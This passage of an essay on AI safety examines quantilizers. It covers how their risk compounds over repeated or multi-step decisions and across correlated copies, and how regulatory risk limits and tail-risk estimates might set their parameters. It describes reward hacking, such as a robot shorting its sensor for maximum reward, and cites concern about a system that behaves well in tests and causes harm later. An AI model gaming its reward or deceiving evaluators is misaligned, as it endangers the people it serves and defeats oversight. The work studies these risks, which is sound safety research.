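| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Taylor's theorem still holds despite this accumulation, since the expected number of contaminations is at most 100 times what it would be under the operators. But a resident's chance of dying, at most one in a million per decision, can reach about 1 in 1,000 over a year of 1,000 decisions. If she has a right not to be exposed to a risk of death above 1 in 500,000, each decision would be permissible on its own, but a year of decisions at that total risk would violate her right.

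The board could instead start from the highest chance of contamination it will accept over a whole year, P, and work back to q. The chance that at least one of n decisions goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so if p is now the operators' chance of contaminating the supply in one decision, it is enough that

n × p/q ≤ P, which is the same as q ≥ n × p/P.

If p is one in a million and P is 1%, q must be at least 0.1 for 1,000 decisions a year. For 10,000 decisions, q must be 1, so the system can only imitate the operators. The calculation holds even if the draws aren't independent, but it assumes that p stays the same whatever the system has done earlier, which is often false.

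### Disasters that take several steps

Suppose contaminating the water supply takes three steps on the same night: switching from the reservoir to the river, taking the purity alarm offline for maintenance, and cutting the dose of disinfectant. The operators take each step on one night in 100, independently, so all three coincide on one night in a million. Each step also saves money. If the system quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01, and the money-saving choice makes up exactly the top 1% every time, it will take all three steps and poison the city on the first night.

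When a disaster needs k steps, separate quantilization can multiply its probability by as much as (1/q)^k, up to the point of certainty. For the three-step disaster, the ceilings are:

| q | Quantilizing the three steps as one plan | Quantilizing each step separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 125,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | certain |

The theorem assumes that an action does the same harm whether the operators or the quantilizer select it, which isn't true here. The alarm is nearly always on and the water nearly always comes from the reservoir when an operator cuts the dose, but the quantilizer may already have turned off the alarm and switched the water source before it makes the same cut. If harms add up across decisions, as small leaks might, quantilizing each decision separately keeps the expected total within 1/q times the operators'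 total. Compounding occurs only when the harm depends on a combination of actions.

Even a large q gives little protection if the harmful combination of choices is long enough. Suppose the operators choose between two pumps each night with equal probability, and one particular sequence of 20 choices would burst a main. Over 20 nights, they would have about a one-in-a-million chance of following that sequence. A system that quantilizes each choice with q = 0.5 could follow it with certainty, even though the operators make each of those choices half the time.

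Something similar happens in experiments. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares ways of keeping a trained system close to a trusted policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). One of its five test environments simulates controlling a patient's blood glucose. Policies that chose nearly the same actions as the trusted one could still produce vastly different glucose levels, because over a long task a small early change can make bad states much more likely later. Training penalised these systems for their average departure from the trusted policy, which is a looser constraint than a quantilizer's cap. The experiment therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how fast a quantilizer's risk would compound.

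### Drawing a whole policy at once

When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The most direct remedy is to treat a complete policy as a single action. Carey had to do this to fit Mountain Car and pinball into the theory. In both, the "action" is a policy for the whole game and the reward is the return over that game. For the waterworks, the base distribution would describe the ways a human team might run the plant for a year. The system would rank those ways by their results and draw one from the top 1%.

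The factor is then 1/q for the entire year, however many steps a disaster takes. If a year under human operators has a 0.1% chance of contamination, a year under the quantilizer has at most a 10% chance. The risk still accumulates, because a human year with more decisions is more dangerous. With 10,000 decisions, the operators' chance is about 1%, and the maximum under the quantilizer rises to nearly 100%. That maximum is higher than the 63% for independent draws because the top 1% of years might be almost the same as the years in which somebody poisons the water.

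The remedy greatly reduces performance. If the savings on different decisions vary independently and follow the same bell curve, good and bad decisions largely cancel out over a year, so even the best 1% of years are not much better than an average one. With 1,000 such decisions a year, drawing from the best 1% of years improves on the operators by only about a thirtieth as much as drawing from the best 1% at every decision (one to the square root of 1,000). Data are also scarce, since the top 1% of a century of records from one waterworks is a single year.

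High-scoring policies may also share a flaw. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that observe the wrong reward in some states. One of their examples is a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If many routes lead to the shower, many policies score highly by going there, and a random draw among them only determines which route the robot takes. Taylor's bound still holds, but it is useless if the shower policies make up more than a fraction q of the base distribution.

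Everitt and colleagues therefore design an agent that chooses at random among policies that get their reward from different states. If only a few states are corrupt, the agent will probably avoid them. In the simplest version, the agent can stay in any state, so it picks one at random from those with high observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues offer the general version for theoretical purposes only, because the agent would have to estimate the value of every policy. The general version's guarantee may also be much weaker if the agent has to spend time travelling between rewarding states.

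The test of the simple agent used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each. With four good tiles, a standard learner got an average true reward of about 0.01, while quantilizing agents got between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agents got between 0.05 and 0.38. The results varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent makes one draw and then stays where it lands.

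A water system could not safely learn in this way. The agent explores until it has visited every state at least once, so if one of the states were a poisoned city, it would poison the city. The theory for the simple agent assumes that it can always get out of any state, and Everitt and colleagues say that their assumptions about movement rarely hold outside toy problems. Their guarantee also concerns average reward over an unlimited time, and one terrible day does not change that average.

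### Limiting the states a system reaches

The designers could prevent some compounding while giving up less performance. They could describe the plant by its state, such as which source it is using, whether the alarm is on and how much disinfectant is going in, and limit the share of time the system spends in any state to 1/q times the operators' share. If the river, the silent alarm and the low dose coincide on one night in a million under the operators, they could coincide on at most one night in 10,000 under a system with q = 0.01. Within that limit, the system could improve every decision instead of choosing among complete years of human decisions. If the designers know all the states and how each action leads from one to another, they can find the best policy under the cap by solving a linear program, which computers can do efficiently.

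The protection covers only harms that depend on the state as the designers have described it. If the description leaves out the alarm, the cap does not stop the system from cutting the dose while the alarm is off. The designers therefore have to know which facts matter to safety, though not how they matter, whereas much of the quantilizer's appeal was that they would need to know so little.

Experiments with softer limits have had mixed results. In the five environments of *Correlated Proxies*, penalising changes in the states a system visits consistently worked better than penalising changes in its actions. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares a safe starting policy, a policy trained on the faulty reward, and a policy trained on the true reward in each of four small simulated tasks. In many cases, no strength of penalty would rank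 the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. A penalty heavy enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the real improvement, because the improvement also departed too far from the starting policy. A cap on each state is a different rule from a penalty on the average, but it would face the same difficulty wherever good new strategies lead to states that the operators rarely reach.

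### Do gains and losses even out?

The long-run defence of expected value seems ideally suited to a system that makes thousands of decisions. In Hansson's example, experts expect 300 traffic deaths a year in a region if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Road accidents are so numerous that chance hardly affects the total, so about 100 more people really will die each year if belts are optional. Someone who wants fewer deaths can safely choose the option with the lower expected number.

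The argument fails for a single decision. Hansson compares a 0.001 chance of killing 50 people with a 0.1 chance of killing one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but nobody can know in advance which option will kill more people, and he sees no compelling reason to prefer the lower average. He allows that the choice might belong to a larger group of decisions that an authority has resolved to make entirely by expected value. A larger group can level out larger disasters.

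The group may have to be very large for the risk to average out. If an authority faced Hansson's choice 1,000 times and always took the option with fewer expected deaths, it would still have about a one in six chance of causing more deaths than if it had always taken the other. After 10,000 choices, that chance would be about 3 in 1,000. The water supply would need an even longer series. For the number of contaminations to come within about 10% of its expected value, the series would have to include roughly 100 of them, and 100 contaminations with 10,000 deaths each would kill everyone in the city before the quantilizer's risk could average out.

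A national authority responsible for many cities could come closer, but Hansson describes two limits on how far grouping can go. The practical limit is that people can handle only so many decisions together, and how they divide them up affects the results. For example, officials may give protecting workers from radiation a different priority depending on whether they group it with other radiation problems or with other workplace hazards. The absolute limit is that some losses, such as a nuclear war or an ecological threat to human life, are too large for anything to offset, even if people made every decision in the world by expected value. A quantilizer that might cause extinction is beyond that limit at any q above zero.

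### One rescue or a hundred

Repetition also changes which attitude to risk seems reasonable. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, considers a computerised rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise will save nobody. The second has the higher expected value, at 1.5 lives, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first after reflection, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. If the chance of saving three were only 34%, the second accident would still have the higher expected value, but it is even harder to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain.

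Now suppose somebody has to make 100 such choices at once, all independent, and must choose the same way each time. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so caution now looks unreasonable.

In Thoma's other example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills the two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, however, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, with only a 0.7% chance that changing lanes kills more than 250.

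So the right design depends on whose decision the machine is making, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent might stand in for its user, or the kind of person it replaces, who would face such a choice at most once in a lifetime, or it might stand in for the designers and regulators who settle thousands of choices together. She argues that a machine acting for the user should be able to share that person's caution, perhaps through an adjustable risk setting, while a machine acting for the designers should be risk-neutral, going by expected value alone.

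This reasoning seems to favour a smaller q for a large fleet of quantilizers. A cautious town that considers only its own supply may refuse to accept a slight chance of disaster in exchange for cheaper water. A company that runs the water in 1,000 towns could argue that gains and losses will even out across them, so it should pick the q with the best expected result.

### When the copies fail together

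Thoma explicitly assumes that the repeated choices are independent, but choices made by copies of one system rarely are. The copies share a utility function, so if under-treatment ranks near the top in one town, it probably will in all of them. Each copy makes its own random draw, but they all draw from rankings with the same mistake.

Suppose instead that, in the lane example, there is a 10% chance that the cars' software misjudges the speed of other vehicles. If it does, changing lanes has a 1% chance of causing the fatal crash, and if it doesn't, changing lanes is perfectly safe. For any one car the chance of the crash is still 0.1%. Over 100,000 situations, though, changing lanes now has a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of killing about 2,000 people. The expected number of deaths is still 200, against about 300 for staying in lane. Changing lanes may still be the better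 policy, but it is now one large gamble rather than an almost certain improvement, and caution is as reasonable for the regulator as it was for the single driver.

The maker could reduce the damage by recalling the cars after the first few dozen crashes. Central control makes this possible, and it helps with water too, if the towns' supplies don't all fail on the same night and somebody finds the cause in time. This only works if some people survive the failure and can learn from it.

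Gains from earlier years can't offset extinction, which ends the series and becomes more likely the longer the series goes on. With q = 0.01, the system in the earlier example that might kill everyone has a ceiling on the probability of extinction of 1 in 10 billion per decision, or 1 in 10 million for a year of 1,000 decisions. If a million copies make 1,000 decisions each, and their draws are independent, the yearly ceiling is about 9.5%.

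Thoma's reason for risk neutrality was that, over a long series of choices, the option with the higher expected value is almost certain to turn out better. But when one loss ends everything, repetition makes the riskier option almost certain to turn out worse. Someone could still defend expected value with Harsanyi's argument, which doesn't depend on repetition. Thoma's conclusion still holds that the view across all the choices differs from a single user's view, but for the worst harms the wider view calls for more caution.

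### Who should set q

Thoma offers two main reasons for leaving such settings to users. First, people reasonably disagree about risk, so governments and companies should perhaps not impose one attitude on everybody. Second, it seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only across a whole fleet. But as she points out, overriding someone's choice is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs. A million other people drink the water that a water manager controls, so the manager's attitude to risk is not a private matter.

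Users also can't work out what q they need by studying only their own system, because the answer depends on how many other systems there are. Suppose the owner of one copy of the extinction-risking system accepts a 1% chance of disaster per year. With 1,000 decisions a year and a base chance of one in a trillion, the earlier formula permits any q above one in 10 million. If a million owners reason the same way and each system carries the full 1% risk, extinction within the year is practically certain. Keeping the total risk from all billion decisions to 1% requires a q of at least 0.1.

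Whoever controls all the copies should therefore set a minimum value of q. They should also decide whether the system quantilizes single steps or whole policies, since a sound q for one can be disastrous for the other. A town that wants more caution can still choose a larger q for its own supply, which preserves much of what Thoma values in adjustable settings. If several companies sell such systems, none of them controls the total, so a regulator has to divide the permitted risk among them.

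This arrangement gives one body a great deal of power over risks that many separate people used to manage, which Thoma considers a serious drawback. It also needs public oversight, for the reasons Maheshwari and Nyholm give in their argument about domination, and on a larger scale than a city board could provide. The body may also know too little to set the limit well. *MONA* (2025), a paper on systems that learn to exploit a faulty reward over several steps, argues that a quantilizer's quantile is difficult to tune and that the right distribution is difficult to set. A regulator can count the copies and their decisions, but the minimum q it calculates is only as accurate as its estimate of p.

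## How small must the chance of catastrophe be, and can that be shown?

To set a minimum value of q, a regulator must decide what yearly chance of disaster to accept, and must know p, the chance that one of the human operators' decisions ends in disaster. Regulators of chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors have published limits on the chance of disaster for decades, though for very different machines. The same arithmetic applies to a quantilizer, but a trustworthy value of p is harder to find.

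### The limits regulators use

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy document from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of work-related risks, describes two boundaries. A risk above the upper boundary is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. A risk below the lower one is broadly acceptable, and HSE usually requires no further action to reduce it. Between the two, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits, provided that whoever creates it makes it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In practice, that means making improvements until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the safety it would add. HSE said in 2025 that it was republishing this framework online and did not intend to change its principles.

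The upper boundary is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public and 1 in 1,000 for a worker. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both. A separate limit covers accidents that kill many people at once. HSE proposes to treat an accident with 50 or more deaths at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

Dutch rules tighten faster as the death toll rises. A decree in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2004), set a limit of one in a million per year on the chance that an accident with dangerous substances would kill a person at the site of a home or other vulnerable building. It also told authorities to compare the risk of larger accidents with three reference values: 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*,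 a chapter of a university textbook, gives the general formula:

highest yearly chance of n or more deaths = 0.001/n².

The textbook calls this limit risk-averse because a risk-neutral one would divide by n instead of n². The Danish EPA (2009), an environmental regulator, reviewed European practice and found that countries had converged on limits of this size for both individuals and large accidents.

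Limits on the acceptable chance of catastrophe vary widely between industries and countries. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which considers whether AI developers should adopt such limits, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

They also give figures for aviation and nuclear power. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The unit matters because, for a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, one in a billion per hour adds up to 1 in 100 per year. For nuclear plants, Britain uses HSE's two boundaries for the public, per plant and per year, and its nuclear regulator, ONR, describes its approach as an application of HSE's framework.

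| Rule | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| British, for workers | Death of one person | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| British, for the public | Death of one person | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| British, broadly acceptable | Death of one person | 1 in 1 million per year |
| British, major industrial sites | 50 or more deaths at once | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| Dutch, at a vulnerable building | Death of one person | 1 in 1 million per year |
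| Dutch reference values | 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths at once | 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1 billion per year |
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |

### From a limit to a value of q

The earlier formula turns a yearly limit into a minimum value of q. If a system makes N decisions a year and T is the highest acceptable chance of contamination in a year, q must be at least about

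N × p/T.

In the water supply example, N is 1,000 and p is one in a million. With the British limit of 1 in 5,000 for accidents that kill 50 or more people, the formula gives a minimum q of 5, but q cannot be larger than 1. Even a system that only imitates the operators fails to meet the limit, because 1,000 of the operators' own decisions carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of contamination, five times what the limit allows.

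To keep q at 0.01, the designers would need either to reduce p to at most 2 in a billion, which is 500 times lower than in the example, or to keep p the same and let the system make only two decisions a year.

The next table repeats the calculation for other limits. The aviation row applies its limit to every hour of a year. The row that scales the British limit is based on the assumption that the acceptable chance falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. The last row extends the Dutch formula from 1,000 deaths to 10,000.

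| Limit | Highest chance in a year | Smallest q if p is 1 in 1 million | Largest p if q is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 for each resident | 0.1 | 1 in 10 million |
| British, for 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 5 | 2 in 1 billion |
| Dutch, for one person | 1 in 1 million for each resident | 10 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Aviation's, for every hour | About 1 in 114,000 | About 114 | About 1 in 11 billion |
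| British, scaled to 10,000 deaths | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| Dutch, extended to 10,000 deaths | 1 in 100 billion | 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

Only the first limit permits any q at all. With q = 0.1, no resident's chance of dying in a year can exceed 1 in 10,000, yet the system may have up to a 1% chance of poisoning 10,000 people. A limit on each person's risk can't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on whether people would die separately or together.

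Britain's regulator also does least about this combination. Officials call the risk of many deaths in one accident "societal risk". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-hazard sites, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the risk is purely societal. Under this policy, companies should make the cheaper improvements voluntarily. There might therefore be little regulatory pressure to reduce the risk of 10,000 deaths from a quantilizer that kept every resident just inside the individual limit.

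Meeting a limit isn't enough under the British framework, because ALARP still applies below it. The obvious way to reduce a quantilizer's risk is to raise q, which gives up some performance. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the ceiling by 0.9 expected deaths per decision, which is worth up to $9 million at the earlier figure of $10 million per death. The city would have to raise q unless it could show that the true risk was well below the ceiling or that the lost performance was worth far more than $9 million per decision.

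### Where the numbers come from

Britain's limit of 1 in 5,000 is based on a judgment about Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several large industrial installations. According to HSE, Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers judged it just tolerable once the sites had made improvements. HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It describes all its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense. Applying them to a waterworks run by software goes beyond what HSE intended.

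Koessler and colleagues find that regulators mostly set risk limits by looking at the risks people already accept, copying another industry, or weighing costs against benefits. Copying seems to be the most common method, which may explain why so many regulators use a limit of one in a million per year for individuals. Regulators rarely weigh costs and benefits systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception, but they borrowed aviation's figure for how much benefit would justify one expected death, and they used companies' revenue to measure benefit.

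Dutch engineers developed a method based on accepted risks while setting standards for flood protection. It assumes that accident statistics reflect the risks society has decided to accept. According to the TU Delft chapter, people who climb mountains accept about a 1 in 100 chance of death per year, because they choose to do it and enjoy it. For driving, the figure is about 1 in 10,000. For living near a factory that brings them no benefit, it is 1 in a million. Flooding falls between driving and the factory, at 1 in 100,000, since nobody chooses to be flooded but people gain something from living in a prosperous delta.

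The standard for flooding probably applies to a water supply too, because residents have little choice about it but get some benefit. The human operators in the example would only just meet that standard, since their 1,000 decisions give each resident a 1 in 100,000 chance of death in a year. A quantilizer with any q below 1 could therefore exceed the limit.

The method is open to Hansson's objection that an accepted risk is not necessarily acceptable. The people of Canvey Island may have had no say in where the installations went, and ministers may have judged the danger tolerable partly because removing the installations would have been expensive. Accident statistics also reflect carelessness and unequal power, as well as considered choices.

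Cost is a better reason for treating old and new dangers differently. HSE is stricter about proposed housing near a chemical plant than about housing that is already there, because refusing permission costs relatively little. For most housing, it advises against significant developments where a resident would have more than a 10 in a million chance of death per year. A city that already has human operators can likewise refuse to install a quantilizer without losing its water supply. A 0.01-quantilizer at its ceiling would give each resident about a 1,000 in a million chance of death per year.

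The published limits are also a poor guide to how safe a well-run industry is. British agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) had about one death per 13,000 workers in 1999/2000, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE notes that the individual limits rarely constrain an activity in practice, because regulators derived them for the activities that are hardest to control. Staying just below such a limit would therefore show only that a design is slightly safer than the worst case anyone was prepared to tolerate.

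Public concern sometimes leads HSE to act on much smaller risks. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning killed about one person in 1.5 million per year in Great Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took firm action, because some of the deaths occurred when landlords skipped simple safety checks to save money. A system that under-treats water to save on disinfectant is closely similar, which suggests that a low probability of catastrophe would not protect the city from criticism.

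Regulators may consider a risk of the worst harms unacceptable at any probability. HSE says that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. Extending the Dutch formula to the extinction of 10 billion people leads to much the same conclusion, because it gives a limit of 1 in 100 sextillion (10^23) per year, and nobody could ever show that a system met it.

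Dutch officials came to doubt whether such figures helped anyone make decisions. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note by Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a network of safety experts, explains that the reference values for large accidents were never a hard legal limit, and that municipalities had some freedom in how they used them. An evaluation found that the concept and its graphs meant little to administrators and citizens. A new law would therefore replace the numerical test with "attention areas", places where an accident could kill people indoors, but keep the limit for individuals. The province of Zuid-Holland still kept a reference value for large accidents in its rules under the new law.

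The new approach still uses probability. To draw an attention area, officials consider only accidents with a yearly chance above one in a billion, and in 2020 they were still discussing whether to use one in 100 million instead. If a danger has no reliable probability, they can't tell whether to include it.

### Thresholds for AI

AI companies have mostly set limits on what their systems can do, which Koessler and colleagues call capability thresholds. For instance, a developer might promise extra safeguards once a model can give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold instead limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Governments also use compute thresholds, which are based on the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk.

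At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these thresholds in terms of capabilities. By the time Koessler and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds. These companies seemed to focus on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm more than on how likely that was.

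Later rules have kept this emphasis. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define tiers of systemic risk by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. The code sets no maximum probability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in a single incident, or more than $1 billion in damage. The number of people is close to HSE's, but the law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", whereas HSE gives a frequency.

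A capability threshold is a poor fit for a quantilizer, because the system may be capable of poisoning a city and its designers claim only that it will rarely do so. To assess that claim, a regulator needs a limit on probability. If anyone knew p, a quantilizer would suit a risk threshold unusually well, because the designers could calculate a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe and compare it with the limit before switching the system on.

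Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company that commits to a threshold in advance can't wait to see the estimate and then call the risk acceptable. Regulators can also hold different dangers to the same standard and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it. But a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A quantilizer's designers would be strongly tempted to do this, since halving the estimate of p lets them halve q and get more performance. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an accident, so that no one assessor controls the final figure.

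They also insist that where AI makes an existing danger worse, regulators should measure the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on Taylor's theorem alone, because the amplification factor is a relative measure.

They advise that, until estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions about powerful AI systems but not determine them. They say the main objection to thresholds is that risk is hard to estimate. There are few past AI accidents to learn from, people understand the systems poorly, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose system might be used for. The water system avoids the last problem because it has one job, but it still needs a figure for p.

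### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose the designers examine n independent decisions by human operators and find that none of them contaminated the water. If the true chance of contamination is p, a clean record of that length has a probability of (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, they need to find the p that makes this probability 5%, because with any higher p they would have been even less likely to see no accidents. For a long record, the answer is very close to

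3/n,

and statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show with 95% confidence that p is at most 2 in a billion, the designers therefore need a record of about 1.5 billion decisions without a contamination. One waterworks making 1,000 decisions a year would take 1.5 million years to produce that record, and 10,000 waterworks would take 150 years. A single contamination in the record would raise the number of decisions needed to about 2.4 billion. If the designers wanted 99.9% confidence, which seems reasonable with 10,000 lives at stake, they would need about 3.5 billion decisions without a contamination.

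Replacing p with 3/n in the earlier formula shows which values of q a clean record can support:

q ≥ 3N/(n × T).

With the British limit of 1 in 5,000 and 1,000 decisions a year, the designers would need 15 million decisions without a catastrophe to justify q = 1, which is plain imitation. A thousand waterworks would take 15 years to produce them. Justifying q = 0.1 would take 150 million, and each further tenfold reduction in q multiplies the number needed by ten.

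A longer record may not help if the decisions in it are too different from the ones the system will face. The rule of three assumes the decisions are independent and each has the same chance of going wrong. Records from 10,000 waterworks would mix old and new equipment, clean and dirty rivers, and careful and careless crews. Decisions at one plant on successive days rely on the same gauges and staff. After a change of disinfectant, part of the record may no longer be relevant.

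If the designers have a computer model of the operators, they can quickly draw 1.5 billion decisions from it, but they then have to find out which of them would have poisoned the city. An engineer working nonstop and spending one minute on each would need about 2,900 years. A simulator could check them faster, but it can only detect dangers its makers thought of. If they left out a chemical reaction, the simulator could mark every decision that causes it as safe, however many decisions the designers sampled.

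Estimating p by counting disasters requires the designers to recognise harmful actions. This undermines much of the quantilizer's appeal, because Taylor's theorem has no such requirement.

The designers need fewer samples if they know which decisions could lead to contamination. Suppose they are sure that contamination can happen only when the plant draws from the river, which it does in 1 decision in 100. They can then examine only those decisions, and 15 million clean ones would be enough. This method, called importance sampling, draws deliberately from the suspicious cases and then corrects the estimate for having done so. It works well when the designers are right about the source, but if contamination can also start in the reservoir, the estimate leaves out that risk.

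Another way is to break the accident into steps. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and smaller accidents. If contamination requires both a dosing error and the failure of a shut-off valve, 30,000 decisions without a dosing error would suggest that such errors happen at most once in 10,000 decisions. Three hundred successful tests of the valve would suggest that it fails at most once in 100. Multiplying these two limits gives one in a million, and requires about a hundredth of the records needed to reach the same limit by counting contaminations.

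The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If a power cut causes one dosing error in ten and always disables the valve, the true figure could be about 1 in 100,000, ten times higher than the multiplication gives. Nuclear and aviation engineers also multiply the chances of separate failures, and they have to look hard for shared causes. A quantilizer's scoring rule may itself be a shared cause, if actions that cut the dose also save money by skipping maintenance on the valve.

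### Looking inside the model

If the base distribution is a neural network that imitates the operators, the quantilizer's designers can study the network itself as well as its output. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses how to estimate the probability that a model behaves catastrophically when such behavior is so rare that even billions of samples might not contain an example.

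It proposes estimating the probability from the structure of the network. In one illustration, a catastrophe happens only if a model's output is too large in 20 different directions at the same time. If researchers could find a feature inside the network responsible for each direction, and each feature was active 1% of the time, they could multiply the 20 chances together. That would give an estimate of 1 in 10^40 without their having seen a catastrophe.

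To do this for a real network, the researchers start with a mathematical description of all the likely inputs and calculate how each layer of the network changes it. Each layer is a simple calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. From the description of the final outputs, they read off the probability of a catastrophic one. In the simplest version, every description is a bell curve in many dimensions, and the researchers track only its average, its spread and the correlations between its parts. A second version describes each layer as a sum of independent features.

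A bell curve may describe ordinary behaviour well and still be badly wrong about the rare events that matter here. The Alignment Research Center recognises this problem in its second version too. A feature that indicates lethal behaviour might barely help predict the model's usual behaviour, so a method that rewards accuracy on typical cases could leave it out. In the Center's experiments, none of its methods had yet outperformed importance sampling.

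The Center also assumes a catastrophe detector, a program that has a reasonable chance of recognising any catastrophic action, and says that it doesn't know how to build one. The designers of the water system may be better placed, because they could define contamination by the concentration of a few known poisons and measure it. But they couldn't design a detector to recognise harms nobody has thought of, which are the best reason for using a quantilizer.

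Rough estimates might be enough for some purposes. The Center's main concern is a system that deliberately behaves well during tests and would cause harm later. It expects that such a system would slip up far more often than an honest one would cause a catastrophe by accident, so researchers could tell the two apart without measuring either rate precisely. A quantilizer's designers need a more precise estimate, because if their estimate of p is ten times too low, the q they calculate will be ten times too small.

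### The ethical gap

A contamination that killed 10,000 people would be obvious when it happened, but slower harms may never show up in the records. Hansson explains why with three imaginary chemicals, each of which gives cancer to 5 out of every 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify every victim. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%. Statisticians can detect that increase, but nobody can tell which patients would have been healthy without the chemical. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, and statisticians can't distinguish that increase from chance.

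As a rough rule, studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it becomes at least about 10% more common. Common fatal illnesses kill around 1 person in 10, so a chemical that causes one of them could kill 1 in 100 of the people exposed to it without anyone noticing. Yet proposed limits on lethal risks are mostly 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and almost never higher than 1 in 10,000. Hansson calls this difference between the risks science can detect and the risks society will accept, a factor of 100 to 10,000, the ethical gap. He suggests allowing for it with safety factors. For example, if society accepts risks below 1 in 100,000, regulators could set the permitted exposure 1,000 times lower than the lowest exposure known to cause harm.

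A quantilizer widens the gap between the risk that designers must rule out and the smallest risk that a study can detect. If society accepts a lethal risk of 1 in 100,000 and the system has q = 0.01, the designers have to be sure that the risk under the human operators is no more than 1 in 10 million. The smallest risk that a study of the operators' customers could detect is still about 1 in 100, so the gap grows from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100,000.

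Suppose that a cheap water treatment that the operators occasionally use causes 50 extra deaths from lung cancer over the lifetimes of the city's million residents. If the quantilizer chose it 100 times as often, and the harm grew in proportion, it would cause 5,000. If the lung cancer rate had been 10%, it would rise to 10.5%, as with Hansson's third chemical. In a population this large, chance alone would not hide the increase, but differences in smoking or air pollution easily could. An apparently normal lung cancer rate, before or after the change, would therefore not show that the water was safe.

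Hansson rejects the view that harms too small to detect are not a concern. Such harms can kill people even if statisticians can't identify the deaths. So a quantilizer's designers can't treat finding no sign of harm in the operators' records as evidence that p is low enough. They need another source of knowledge, such as toxicology or chemistry.

### When the estimate is wrong

Arguments from chemistry or engineering can produce very small probabilities, but they can also contain mistakes. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about risks that are very unlikely and would be very harmful. If an argument concludes that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw may matter more than the conclusion. The overall probability is

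(chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is) + (chance it is flawed × chance of disaster if it is).

The paper's examples include the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which was far more powerful than predicted because its designers overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Their prediction would have been wrong even if they had made no errors in calculation.

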